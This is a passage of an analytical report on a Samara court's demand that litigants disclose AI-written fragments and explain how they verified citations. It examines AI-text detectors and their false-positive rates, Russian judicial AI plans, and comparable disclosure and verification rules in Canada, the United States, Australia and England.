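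Few judges anywhere have time to read every ruling that the parties cite. The average Russian magistrate hears 490 cases a month, or more than 20 per working day, according to Российская газета's *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (2026). That figure does not apply to Samara's arbitrazh judges, because magistrates handle small disputes in the other branch of the courts.

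Courts of general jurisdiction have more difficulty checking citations because they publish their decisions on many separate websites, often without the parties' names, and leave out some kinds of case. A district judge who cannot find a cited decision therefore has less reason to conclude that a chatbot invented it.

In either branch, somebody still has to read a ruling that does exist to see whether it supports the argument.

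### Who wrote the paragraph

A court that doubts a party's account of which passages AI wrote might use an AI-text detector. Most detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI-generated text. Others measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

A detector can miss generated text or flag text that a person wrote. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. This rate matters most in court because each false positive makes an honest party look dishonest.

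The best commercial detectors are now very good at the simplest task, which is telling human passages from generated ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on almost 2,000 human passages, including news articles, reviews, novels and CVs, and on versions that language models had written. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, almost never flagged human text as generated or missed generated text. It was also the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% or less without missing much generated text. The open-source detector did far worse, so a court that picked a free tool could get very poor results.

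Either a person or a model wrote each of those passages, but many court filings are the work of both. For *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had language models polish human texts to different degrees, from slight corrections to heavy rewriting, and ran more than 11,000 samples through a range of detectors. The detectors often flagged text that a model had only lightly edited, and they were poor at telling light polishing from heavy. A judge who used a detector to check a disclosure could therefore conclude that a chatbot wrote a paragraph when a director wrote it and used the chatbot only to correct the grammar.

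Detectors may also mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI output. In an early study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that people had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-generated. Newer detectors are much better, but similar errors could occur in Russian courts, where many parties write in Russian as a second language.

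Some research also covers Russian text. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh et al., 2025) presents a collection of English and Russian texts that marks, character by character, where the generated parts begin and end. Developers can use it to train software to answer the question the Samara court asks. None of these studies gives a false-positive rate for Russian court filings.

That rate could well be higher for legal documents than for news articles, because legal writing is so formulaic. Thousands of claims end with the same request in nearly the same words, and lawyers copy whole paragraphs from their earlier cases. A detector that looks for predictable text will tend to find it there. In *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI*, Benj Edwards (2023) described an extreme example, the Constitution, which appears so often in training data that every word of it is predictable to models.

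People can also be good detectors. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes a study in which five such people were shown 300 English articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. A judge who reads filings all day and regularly uses chatbots may develop a similar skill. But a Samara judge usually sits alone, so there is no majority vote to correct a wrong guess, and the impression that a filing reads like a chatbot's writing is a poor reason to fine anyone.

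### What a false-positive rate means for 1,000 filings

A court would be more interested in running a detector on filings from parties that say they used no AI, since it would have no reason to check a party that admits using AI throughout. Suppose 1,000 filings come with a statement that no AI was used, 50 of the statements are false, and the detector catches 90% of the generated filings. The number of honest parties it flags then depends on its false-positive rate.

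| False-positive rate | Honest filings flagged | Generated filings flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 5 | 45 | 10% |
| 1% | About 10 | 45 | 17% |
| 5% | About 48 | 45 | 51% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

In general, if a share *s* of the filings contains generated text, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and has a false-positive rate of *f*, the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *s*) / (*f*(1 − *s*) + *ds*). This result depends heavily on *s*. If 300 of the 1,000 statements were false instead of 50, only 2.5% of the flags would be wrong at a false-positive rate of 1%. Nobody knows *s* for Samara, so a judge who sees a flag cannot tell how likely it is to be right.

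More honest parties would be wrongly flagged if the court tested individual fragments, as the Samara demand would require. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written paragraphs and its errors are independent, the chance that an entirely human filing of 40 paragraphs has at least one flagged paragraph is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. Out of 1,000 such filings, about 330 honest parties would have to explain themselves. Errors probably cluster in filings with a lot of standard wording, which would lower that number. But a detector has less text to work with in a single paragraph than in a whole document, so the 1% error rate may be too low.

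Russian courts decided more than 34 million cases of all kinds in 2025, according to the chief justice's report (Верховный суд РФ, *Доклад Председателя Верховного Суда на итоговом совещании за 2025 год*, 2026). If each case had just one human-written filing, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag 170,000 filings a year as AI-written.

A judge could reasonably check the citations in a flagged paragraph, but should not go further because of the flag, and certainly should not find that a party lied. Even a correct flag does not prove a lie, because the party may have copied the passage from a website, as StroyAktiv said it had done with its rulings.

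Better evidence of authorship sometimes exists. A party may leave a chatbot's closing offer of further help at the bottom of a claim, which is nearly conclusive. The file's editing history or a saved chatbot conversation can also show who wrote what, but the party holds both.

### How the party checked

A judge can refute a statement such as "We opened each ruling and compared the quotations" but cannot really confirm it, because there were no outside witnesses. If a quotation does not match the original, the party either did not compare it or compared it badly. Even if every quotation matches, the chatbot may have got them right without the party checking them.

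This asymmetry is less of a problem than it seems, because the judge wants accurate filings, and an accurate filing that nobody checked does no harm in that case. The statement works mainly as a commitment. If the filing is inaccurate, a party that described its checks in detail is in a worse position than one that did not, because it can no longer say that it did not think to check.

Without knowing whether AI was involved, a judge can also ask for things that are easy to produce only if somebody did the work. A party that attaches the cited ruling has at least found it, and a spreadsheet of the penalty calculation lets the judge see which day the party started counting from. The judge may also interview the parties during preparation and ask what a cited case was about, which a director who read the ruling last week can easily answer.

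### The courts' own software

The Supreme Court plans tools that could do some of this checking. Its Concept of 3 September 2026 (order No. 59-P) sets targets for 2030. According to Парламентская газета's *Более 95% судей в России начнут использовать ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), the targets are for AI to analyse evidence and identify contradictions with more than 90% accuracy, and for judges to approve at least 80% of AI drafts without major edits.

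Denis Kunev, a Supreme Court judge who heads the Court's centre for AI, says that in large cases the software will summarise the parties' arguments and list contradictions, with the document and passage for each (РАПСИ, *Нейросети дадут подсказки истцам и укажут на противоречия документов*, 2026). For example, if two documents give different dates for the performance of an obligation, the system will alert the judge, who will decide whether the difference matters.

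Such a tool could expose some false disclosures. Suppose a supplier says it has recalculated a penalty from the payment date in the contract, but the penalty in the claim starts a day too early. The software could show the two dates side by side, and the judge would see that the recalculation was wrong or never took place. The tool would be much less useful against an invented ruling, because a chatbot writes its quotations to fit the argument around them, so a false paragraph can be consistent with the rest of the file.

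It is also unclear what 90% accuracy means here. If it means that the software finds nine out of ten contradictions, it has about a 59% chance of finding all the contradictions in a file that contains five. A judge who relied only on the list would miss at least one contradiction in about two out of five such files. Kunev's requirement that the software always name the document and passage lets the judge dismiss false alarms quickly, but it does not help the judge find contradictions the software missed.

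Another of Kunev's plans addresses invented citations more directly. According to РАПСИ's *Логика судебного акта и галлюцинации ИИ* (2026), the Court wants to check whether the documents its AI cites exist, whether the AI reports their content accurately, and whether they answer the question. Kunev was talking about the courts' own AI, but a program that can look up a case number and compare a quotation can do so whoever supplied them, so courts could run the same check on every filing. That would do more against false citations than disclosure would, and it would also catch false citations in text copied from a website.

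The program would need a wide enough collection of rulings. Kunev spoke of official sources, meaning verified Supreme Court decisions that have taken legal effect. StroyAktiv's missing rulings were attributed to a district court, so checking only Supreme Court decisions could not have shown that they were invented.

For now, a judge in Samara probably checks citations by hand. The trials so far have mostly concerned the transcription of hearings. Российская газета reports that courts in ten regions transcribed more than 6,900 hours of audio, and it lists the 21 regions in the second stage, which do not include Samara Region. The Court plans to pilot further services in the first quarter of 2027 and give every court access in the second quarter, according to CNews's *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* (2026). One quarter is a very short time to evaluate a pilot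 and fix any problems.

The courts have also been trying out general language models. Garant.ru mentions a test of four. According to Вести's *Верховный суд использует пять моделей ИИ* (2026), the chief justice, Igor Krasnov, said in September that the Supreme Court was using five AI models in its work. These numbers show that the courts are interested, but they don't measure how often the models are right.

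Kunev said a planned system of prompts will warn applicants in real time if a document is missing, the court fee looks wrong or they may have chosen the wrong court. *On Artificial Intelligence Application in Court Practice* (2026) lists required details, attachments, deadlines and fees among the formal requirements that an algorithm can verify. If parliament made AI disclosure compulsory, the same software could check that a claim included a disclosure, but not that the disclosure was true.

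Российская газета adds that AI will help citizens write their applications. A court that offers this service and also asks for a disclosure will have to decide whether people must report using the court's own tool. It would make more sense for the service to record what it wrote and mark those passages automatically, which would give the judge a more accurate account than most people could give from memory.

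### Whether judges disclose their own use

Parties might reasonably ask the judge the same question. No published account of the Concept mentions a duty to tell the parties that AI helped with a ruling. Under the Concept, a human judge still makes the decision and must check that the case file supports every circumstance in an AI draft and that every legal reference is genuine and applicable. According to РАПСИ, the system will also log each interaction with a user for later review. These logs will be far more detailed than any record a party keeps, but the reports do not suggest that the parties will be able to see them.

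The framework law on AI does not seem to fill the gap. It took effect on 1 September 2026 and sets out general principles but leaves sector-specific rules for later, according to AI Atlas' *Russia*, an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice.

RT's *Специалист Охотин: ИИ не должен подменять судью при оценке доказательств* (2026) reports that Sergei Okhotin, head of the Centre for International Law, wants parties to be able to find out when AI has substantially influenced a decision and to demand a check. Under his proposal, courts would have to keep records of what the AI did and control access to them so that nobody could use them to pressure the judge. This is one commentator's proposal, and it suggests that parties have no such right at present.

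One can reasonably argue that judges should be treated differently from parties, because a judge must give reasons, and a party that finds an invented ruling in a judgment can appeal whether or not the judge admits to using AI. But the judge and the opponent can also look up any ruling a party cites, and the Samara court evidently thinks that this is not enough. The case for disclosure is stronger still where AI summarises evidence. If software leaves an important email out of its summary and the judge never reads the original, the losing party may be unable to tell from the judgment what went wrong.

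Krasnov's answer is to train judges. In an interview summarised in Вести's *Краснов заявил, что ИИ не должен заменять усмотрение судьи* (2026), he said that when an AI system proposes a legal position with references to case law, the judge has to look for errors and assess it independently. Коммерсантъ's *Краснов рассказал о подготовке судей к работе в эпоху ИИ* (2026) reports that judges' training now includes exercises in this, as well as exercises on video that AI has created or altered. A judge with that training should also be better at reading a party's AI-written argument.

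### Less trust in those who disclose

The most serious practical objection is that people may be penalised for disclosing their AI use honestly. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. The effect appeared for professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds. It changed little with the wording of the disclosure or with whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

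In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) asked lay people how willing they would be to act on legal advice from a language model or from a lawyer. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice, but those who knew it showed no such preference. A good AI-written argument could therefore become less persuasive once the party discloses its source.

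Neither study involved judges, who must decide on the law and the evidence and explain their decision in writing. Professional training probably reduces the effect but is unlikely to remove it. A judge who has recently found an invented ruling in one AI-assisted claim will read the next one with some suspicion. The wording results also suggest that adding a statement that everything was carefully checked is unlikely to restore the lost trust.

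Schilke and Reimann found strong support for disclosure in one respect: people lost even more trust in someone whose AI use was exposed by a third party than in someone who disclosed it. A litigant's decision therefore depends on the risk of exposure. That risk is low for an error-free paragraph of argument, which nobody can trace to a chatbot with any certainty, and high for an invented citation, which the other side has every reason to look up. Litigants who checked their work therefore have the least to fear from staying silent, and a rule that makes people trust them less for disclosing creates the wrong incentives.

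Asking everyone for a verification statement would largely solve this, because it would not single out chatbot users and the judge would still learn how each party checked its citations. The judge would not learn which passages AI wrote, but that information is hard to verify, so losing it is not a great loss for legal argument, though it matters more for evidence.

### People without lawyers

A chatbot may be the only help available to someone who cannot afford a lawyer, and the Samara demand gives that person one more thing to get wrong. A law firm can write a standard disclosure once and adapt it for every case, but an entrepreneur with a single dispute has to work out what counts as a generated fragment, perhaps after the chatbot wrote almost everything. Some people will hide their use of AI out of fear, and some may give up on a good claim.

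Describing the checks takes only a few sentences. The checks themselves take longer, but a party has to make them anyway to avoid a fine. The objection that this is a burden is stronger when a person without legal training has to decide whether a real ruling supports the argument. Such a person may honestly answer, "I found the ruling but am not sure that I understood it," and a court that wants honest answers should not hold that against them.

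A short standard form would help. Parties could use it to state whether AI supplied any court decisions, quotations, facts or figures, and how they checked each one. The form could include a link to the register and an example, and the court could put it next to the button for uploading a claim. Without a standard form, people who are good at writing to courts will give better disclosures than people who are not, regardless of how well they checked the AI's output.

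### Confidential preparation

Disclosure also shows the opponent which paragraphs the party did not write, and perhaps that the party has no lawyer or that its lawyer delegates work to a chatbot. The opponent could use this to press for a cheap settlement or to attack the weakest paragraphs first.

However, these paragraphs are already in the claim, where the opponent can attack them anyway. The party's doubts and its questions to the chatbot stay private as long as the court asks only about the finished text. That would change if a judge who doubted a disclosure demanded the whole conversation, which often includes things the party would otherwise tell only its lawyer. A judge can nearly always avoid this by asking for the cited ruling instead.

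### AI in ordinary editors

Marking AI-generated fragments was already difficult when people had to paste them in from a separate chatbot. It is harder now that word processors, browsers and email programs all offer to finish sentences or rewrite paragraphs. A lawyer may accept 50 small suggestions in an afternoon and later remember none of them. If the court requires lawyers to disclose every suggestion, careful lawyers will protect themselves by writing that AI may have contributed to any part of the document, which is true but useless to the judge.

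Defenders of disclosure can answer that a suggestion matters only if it changes the content. Changing "the Buyer failed to effect payment" to "the Buyer did not pay" does no harm, but adding "as courts have consistently held" might. But people have to notice the difference, and these suggestions are easy to accept without reading closely.

Software could record which passages it generated, and some editors already store a detailed history of changes. But a typical claim passes through several programs and several people before somebody files it as a PDF, and the history is usually lost along the way. As AI writes more of each document, knowing which parts it wrote will probably become of little use, but it will still be useful to know who checked each cited ruling and how.

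### Does having to describe the checks prompt people to make them?

The best argument for the Samara practice is that it prompts people to check their citations, even if the court cannot verify what they disclose. A director who has to write down how the company checked its citations will notice if it has not. Most people would then rather spend an hour checking them in the register than lie to a judge.

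Psychological research gives this some support. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that having to justify oneself leads to more careful thinking only when people know in advance that they will have to answer to someone whose views they don't know. That person must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, care about accuracy, and be interested in how they reached their conclusion. A judge who asks how a party checked its filing meets these conditions fairly well.

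The Samara practice only partly meets the condition about timing, because the court puts the question to claimants after they have filed. People who have committed to a position tend to defend it, and a claimant who discovers that a cited ruling cannot be found must either withdraw the citation or invent an explanation. The practice would work better if the court asked when claimants file, for example through the online system.

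There is also reason to be cautious about declarations in general. A well-known study reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal and colleagues (2020), who included the original researchers, could not reproduce this result in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, and the journal later retracted the original paper over fabricated data. The experiments compared two places for a signature, so they do not show that declarations are useless, but they do show that a plausible claim about forms and honesty can easily be wrong. A standard sentence copied into every claim would probably change very little, while a question that needs a specific answer has a better chance of making a difference.

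The Samara court could test whether the question helps by including it in a randomly chosen half of its preparation orders and having clerks look up every ruling cited in the responses. If 5% of responses normally contain a ruling that nobody can find, and the question halves that share, about 900 responses in each group would give the court an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The court registers far more cases than that every year, so it could have an answer within months.

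## How courts in other countries handle AI use in filings

Some courts outside Russia require parties to disclose AI use in filings, and others require a verification statement. Many have no special rule and punish invented citations under the existing duty not to mislead the court, much as Russia's arbitrazh courts have used their general power to fine.

### Rules that require disclosure

The Federal Court of Canada introduced a disclosure rule on 20 December 2023. It required any document with AI-generated content to open with a declaration of that fact (Pharma in Brief, 2024). The current version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (Federal Court of Canada, 2024), is a notice dated 7 May 2024 that binds lawyers, parties without lawyers and interveners. Its sample declaration states that AI "was used to generate content in this document at paragraphs 20-30", whereas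 the 2023 sample did not mention paragraphs.

A party has to make the declaration when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". Text that comes directly from AI counts, whether somebody pasted it from a chatbot or a built-in tool produced it. A party does not have to declare AI that only criticised a draft or suggested changes, if a person considered the suggestions and made the changes by hand. Voice recognition and document editing software are also exempt. This is clearer than anything Life.ru reports from Samara, but, oddly, a lawyer who pastes in an improved sentence has to declare it, while one who reads the same suggestion and types it in may not have to.

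Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, gave litigants a simpler test in a video. They should ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. By that test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases has to declare the AI use even after confirming that every case exists, according to *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024). A party also has to declare a translation made by AI.

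The notice covers only documents prepared for the lawsuit, not existing ones such as an old contract or invoice. Expert reports are also exempt, because the court expects experts to disclose AI use when they describe their methods. According to the E-TIPS Newsletter, the court revised the notice after less than five months to address questions from its working group on AI, most of them about the declaration.

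The Federal Court of Canada also promises that declaring AI use will not in itself count against a party. This is a sensible response to the finding that people have less trust in those who disclose it, though judges may find the promise hard to keep.

The notice sets no penalty for leaving the declaration out. In June 2025 an associate judge nevertheless ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally for failing to disclose AI use, which the judge had discovered through two fake citations. It was the first order of its kind in that court. Paul Crampton, then the chief justice, said the court would not hesitate to order higher sums or begin contempt proceedings, according to *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025).

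### Two declarations in ten months

The Canadian court also provides the best evidence on whether people obey a disclosure rule, and it suggests that few do. By November 2024 the court had received two declarations, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. If AI had written part of a filing in just 1% of those cases, about 240 of them should have contained a declaration, and fewer than 1% of the parties who should have declared AI use would have done so.

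A year later, Crampton still found it "disconcerting" that so few lawyers disclosed AI use. He said that when speakers at legal conferences asked who used AI, more than half the room raised their hands. Some of those lawyers may use AI only for emails or research and write every filing unaided, so the show of hands does not measure how many broke the disclosure rule. Still, with so many lawyers using AI, it is very hard to believe that only a handful of filings required a declaration.

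It is unclear why compliance was so low. Some lawyers may not have known about the notice, which is presumably why the judges made videos. Others may have expected a declaration to hurt their clients despite the court's promise. The rule was compulsory, public and fairly well drafted, and it came from a national court. A paragraph in a Samara order is harder to overlook, because it goes directly to the parties in a particular case.

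### Other versions of disclosure

The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Practice notice* (2026), in force since 7 September, requires parties before that tribunal always to disclose AI transcription and translation. They need not disclose spellchecking, grammar correction or formatting unless the tool generates or materially changes the wording. The Russian Plenum's sentence on facts obtained with AI, by contrast, leaves open whether transcripts and translations count.

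In the United States, individual federal judges can issue standing orders for the cases assigned to them. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires every filing before one judge to contain a certificate "regarding the use, or non-use, of generative AI". Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If AI drafted any of the language, they must also certify that a person checked it for accuracy and that every citation refers to a real authority. Text still counts as AI-drafted after a person has edited it, so the Colorado order covers more text written by both people and AI than the Canadian notice does.

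Under an order of 16 April by Davis (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Texas, the court assumes that a filing without an AI certificate was prepared without AI. A lawyer who used a chatbot and omits the certificate has therefore misinformed the judge. Possible sanctions include striking the filing, dismissing the case and ordering payment. In Colorado, by contrast, a missing certificate is a breach even if nobody used AI. It is unclear from reports of the Samara demand whether a filing that does not mention AI is taken to mean that none was used or is itself a breach.

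The Federal Court of Australia chose a more flexible rule after a consultation that began in April 2025. Chief Justice Mortimer issued the court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* on 16 April 2026. The note supports the technology in general terms, for reasons such as lower legal costs and better access to justice. In a media release, the chief justice explained that the note identifies when disclosure may be required, including when the court directs it, and that parties remain accountable for everything they file. A judge can therefore ask about AI use when it is relevant, without requiring a declaration in every case.

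### Rules that require verification

The newest verification rule comes from the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado and several neighbouring states. It is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. The court opened public comment on 18 September 2026 and published the final rules on 20 November, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*.

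Lawyers and parties without lawyers will have to certify that a person checked the document before filing. РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026) lists what that person must verify:

- every cited authority exists
- the quotations and references are accurate
- the cited decisions actually support the arguments
- the case record supports the factual claims

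The third item is the most valuable, because no one can check it by searching for a case number. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans, which wrote in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. A rule that covered only whether the cited cases exist would miss these errors.

Press accounts differ on who has to file the certificate. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, described the September draft as applying to documents prepared with AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, also writes of review for filings that use AI, but then describes certification of "all cited authorities and quotations" without that condition. If everyone has to file the certificate, it is only a verification statement. If only AI users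 have to file it, it also discloses AI use, and a party that wants to hide that use will leave it out.

On its own initiative or at the other side's request, the court can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines, start disciplinary proceedings against a lawyer and make the offender pay the other side's legal costs. The signing lawyer, the client or both may be liable, so a client, unlike the fined Russian companies, may not have to pay for a made-up case cited by its lawyer.

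Two earlier cases help explain the rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, decided on 3 December 2025, the court found that a woman without a lawyer had cited 11 non-existent decisions in her brief. It gave the false citations as an alternative ground for dismissing her appeal and ordered her to make a sworn statement about AI in all future filings there, according to CaseMine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. A case against Frontier Airlines followed in February 2026, apparently the second in which the court had dealt with false AI-generated material, as Colorado Politics (2026) reported.

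Chris Wolpert, the court's clerk, acknowledged to Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but he justified the new certificate by saying that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that nobody had properly checked. Someone who already ignores the duty may sign the certificate without reading it. It is more likely to help people who have never heard of the duty, particularly those without lawyers, and people who sign it can't excuse an unchecked filing by saying they didn't know they had to check.

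Other American courts have adopted different rules for verifying AI output. The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas used to require only parties without lawyers to verify computer-generated content. According to the law firm Snell & Wilmer, the court extended the duty to all litigants in October 2025 because lawyers now rely on AI too and it had seen more and more unchecked filings. The change was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. In June 2026 Connecticut's state judges ordered lawyers and unrepresented parties to independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that AI produces. They threatened sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

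Florida's 2026 amendment may be the simplest approach. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* quotes it as requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". That wording does not mention AI, so it applies whether or not the party used AI to find the authorities.

### Courts that rely on existing duties

The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule before the Tenth did, and rejected it. The rule, proposed in November 2023, would have required lawyers and unrepresented parties to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document or that they had reviewed all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. Under the wording published by The Texas Lawbook, the court could have imposed sanctions or struck the document if the certificate was false or missing.

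In 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dropped its plan to require a certificate on AI use in filings after lawyers objected that existing procedural rules were enough. This is the clearest example of a court abandoning an AI certificate, although the certificate never took effect. The objection has some merit, since the court was able to fine a lawyer $2,500 without a new rule in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026. It wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

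England and Wales also seem to rely mainly on existing duties. In the *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025, the High Court reminded lawyers that they must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it. A breach can lead to a public reprimand, an order for costs, a referral to the lawyer's regulator or, in the worst cases, contempt proceedings.

A recent prosecution case shows why a disclosure rule might not have helped. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and that two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Many people would not think of an ordinary web search as using AI, so they could sincerely leave it out of a disclosure. Trying to look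 up the precedent would have revealed the problem at once.

Existing duties also apply to evidence. In an English assault case, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. The officer lost their frontline role. Disclosing the AI use would have helped the judge more than a citation check, because the judge needed to know whose words the statement contained.

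The Canadian court identified a weakness in this approach in its notice. People who represent themselves do not owe the special duties that lawyers owe as officers of the court. The judges thought it unfair to impose AI duties only on unrepresented people while trusting lawyers to follow their professional rules, so they required the same declaration from both. American procedural rules narrow this gap because anyone who signs a filing vouches for it. The duty of good faith in Russia's Arbitrazh Procedure Code likewise covers every participant.

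### The Ninth Circuit's sanction of June 2026

The Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court based in San Francisco, had no general AI rule when it decided *Lnu v. Blanche*, an immigration case, on 3 June 2026. Two lawyers for the plaintiffs had filed documents citing court decisions that did not exist. They said the errors were typographical and denied that AI had caused them.

The three judges did not believe the lawyers. They reprimanded both, fined each $2,500 and suspended them from practising in that court for six months, according to SUD.UA's *In the USA, the court harshly punished lawyers for fabricated cases* (2026), which draws on Reuters. For the next two years, the lawyers must also disclose in their filings whether they used generative AI and, if so, which program.

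The judges held that the source of the errors did not affect the legal analysis, since lawyers can invent citations without any technology. They gave great weight to the lawyers' conduct afterwards, finding that both had breached their duty of candour by refusing to admit what the court saw as obvious AI use. One of them had filed a corrected document without telling the court that the original citations were fabricated, which the judges treated as a further deception.

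Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the court as writing that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they asked to correct the document. A party that finds an invented citation in its own filing should therefore tell the court and the other side what was wrong and where it came from, because quietly replacing the page can make things worse.

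The court also used disclosure as a penalty for two people who had lost its trust, as the Tenth Circuit had done in *Moore*. Targeted disclosure avoids some of the usual objections because honest parties do not have to label their paragraphs and the judge has a specific reason for wanting the information.

### How many cases courts have found

The most widely used worldwide count of AI hallucinations in legal filings is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through readers' tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels information from decisions.

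Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts decisions, not filings or fines. It normally includes a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, although the database includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. It leaves out false citations that no court noticed and those that a judge ignored or dealt with orally.

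It also covers some countries much better than others. In October, 1,492 of its 2,184 cases came from the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Vaquill attributed 885 of the American entries to parties without lawyers and 587 to lawyers. The classification seems fairly reliable. A researcher at Stanford CIS, a law school centre, checked 117 American entries labelled as involving lawyers and similar professionals in 2025 and found that two concerned unrepresented parties and one was a duplicate.

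The number of British court cases reported to involve AI problems depends heavily on the counting method. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 cases across the United Kingdom by late October, but that total includes suspected cases and is not limited to one year.

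These numbers are small compared with the number of lawsuits. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American cases in Charlotin's database with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, which works out to one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio concedes that this is a minimum, because nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed. Many of the 40 million cases also probably ended without any brief citing case law. On balance, Charlotin does not consider hallucinations a major problem.

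### Whether the rules made invented citations rarer

Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The third-quarter count was 19% lower than the first. The total for 2026 so far, 1,390, is still higher than the 944 cases from all earlier years combined.

The latest figures will also rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have belonged to earlier periods, assuming Charlotin removed none. Counts for recent quarters are always too low until more cases are found, though this delay probably does not explain the whole decline.

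Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and partly to greater awareness. That is plausible, and it makes the effect of court rules hard to isolate, because models also improved for litigants in courts that had no rule. Sanctions and news coverage spread across borders too. No published study seems to have compared similar courts with and without a rule, before and after its adoption.

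The Tenth Circuit's rule will provide a starting date for such a comparison, but one appeals court has too few cases to show whether the rule works. If the court normally found two filings with invented citations a year, there would be about a 14% chance of it finding none in 2027 even if the rule had no effect. A useful study would have to pool many courts. It would also have to search their filings directly, because a new rule may make judges look harder and so find more cases.

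Canada's disclosure requirements led to few declarations of AI use in their first two years. They may still have prompted some lawyers to check their citations or stop using AI in filings, but this cannot be determined from the number of declarations.

### Where the Samara demand fits

The Samara demand requires both disclosure of AI use and a verification statement. This combination is not new, since the Colorado order also requires both.

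| Court | Who must make a statement | What it must contain | Generated passages identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Parties whose filings contain AI-generated content | That AI generated content | Yes, by paragraph |
| One judge in Colorado | Everyone who drafted a filing | Use or non-use of AI, and human review of any AI text | Not in the certificate's main terms |
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Lawyers and unrepresented parties; accounts differ on whether AI use is the trigger | That a person checked the authorities, quotations and arguments | No |
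| Ninth Circuit's sanction | The two lawyers it punished | Use or non-use of AI, and the program's name | None reported |
| Samara, as Life.ru reports it | Parties that used AI | Use of AI and how the party checked the information | Yes, by fragment |

The Samara demand to mark generated fragments is much like what the Canadian court has asked for since May 2024. The Canadian court lets a party name a range of paragraphs and provides a model sentence, whereas "fragment" in the Samara demand could mean a paragraph, a sentence or a single case number. The Canadian court also exempts documents that were not prepared for the lawsuit, while the Samara list includes evidence with no reported exception.

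The request in Samara is more unusual because a party has to describe how it checked. The Colorado and Tenth Circuit certificates only require a person to confirm that somebody did the checking, which a lawyer can do with a standard sentence.

The Samara court also differs in how it introduced its demand. The Canadian, Australian and Tenth Circuit rules are public documents with a date and a defined scope, and the Australian and Tenth Circuit judges consulted the public first. No such document has been found for the Samara court or for Russian courts as a whole. Australian judges can also require disclosure in a particular case, but under a published practice note that parties can read before they start writing.
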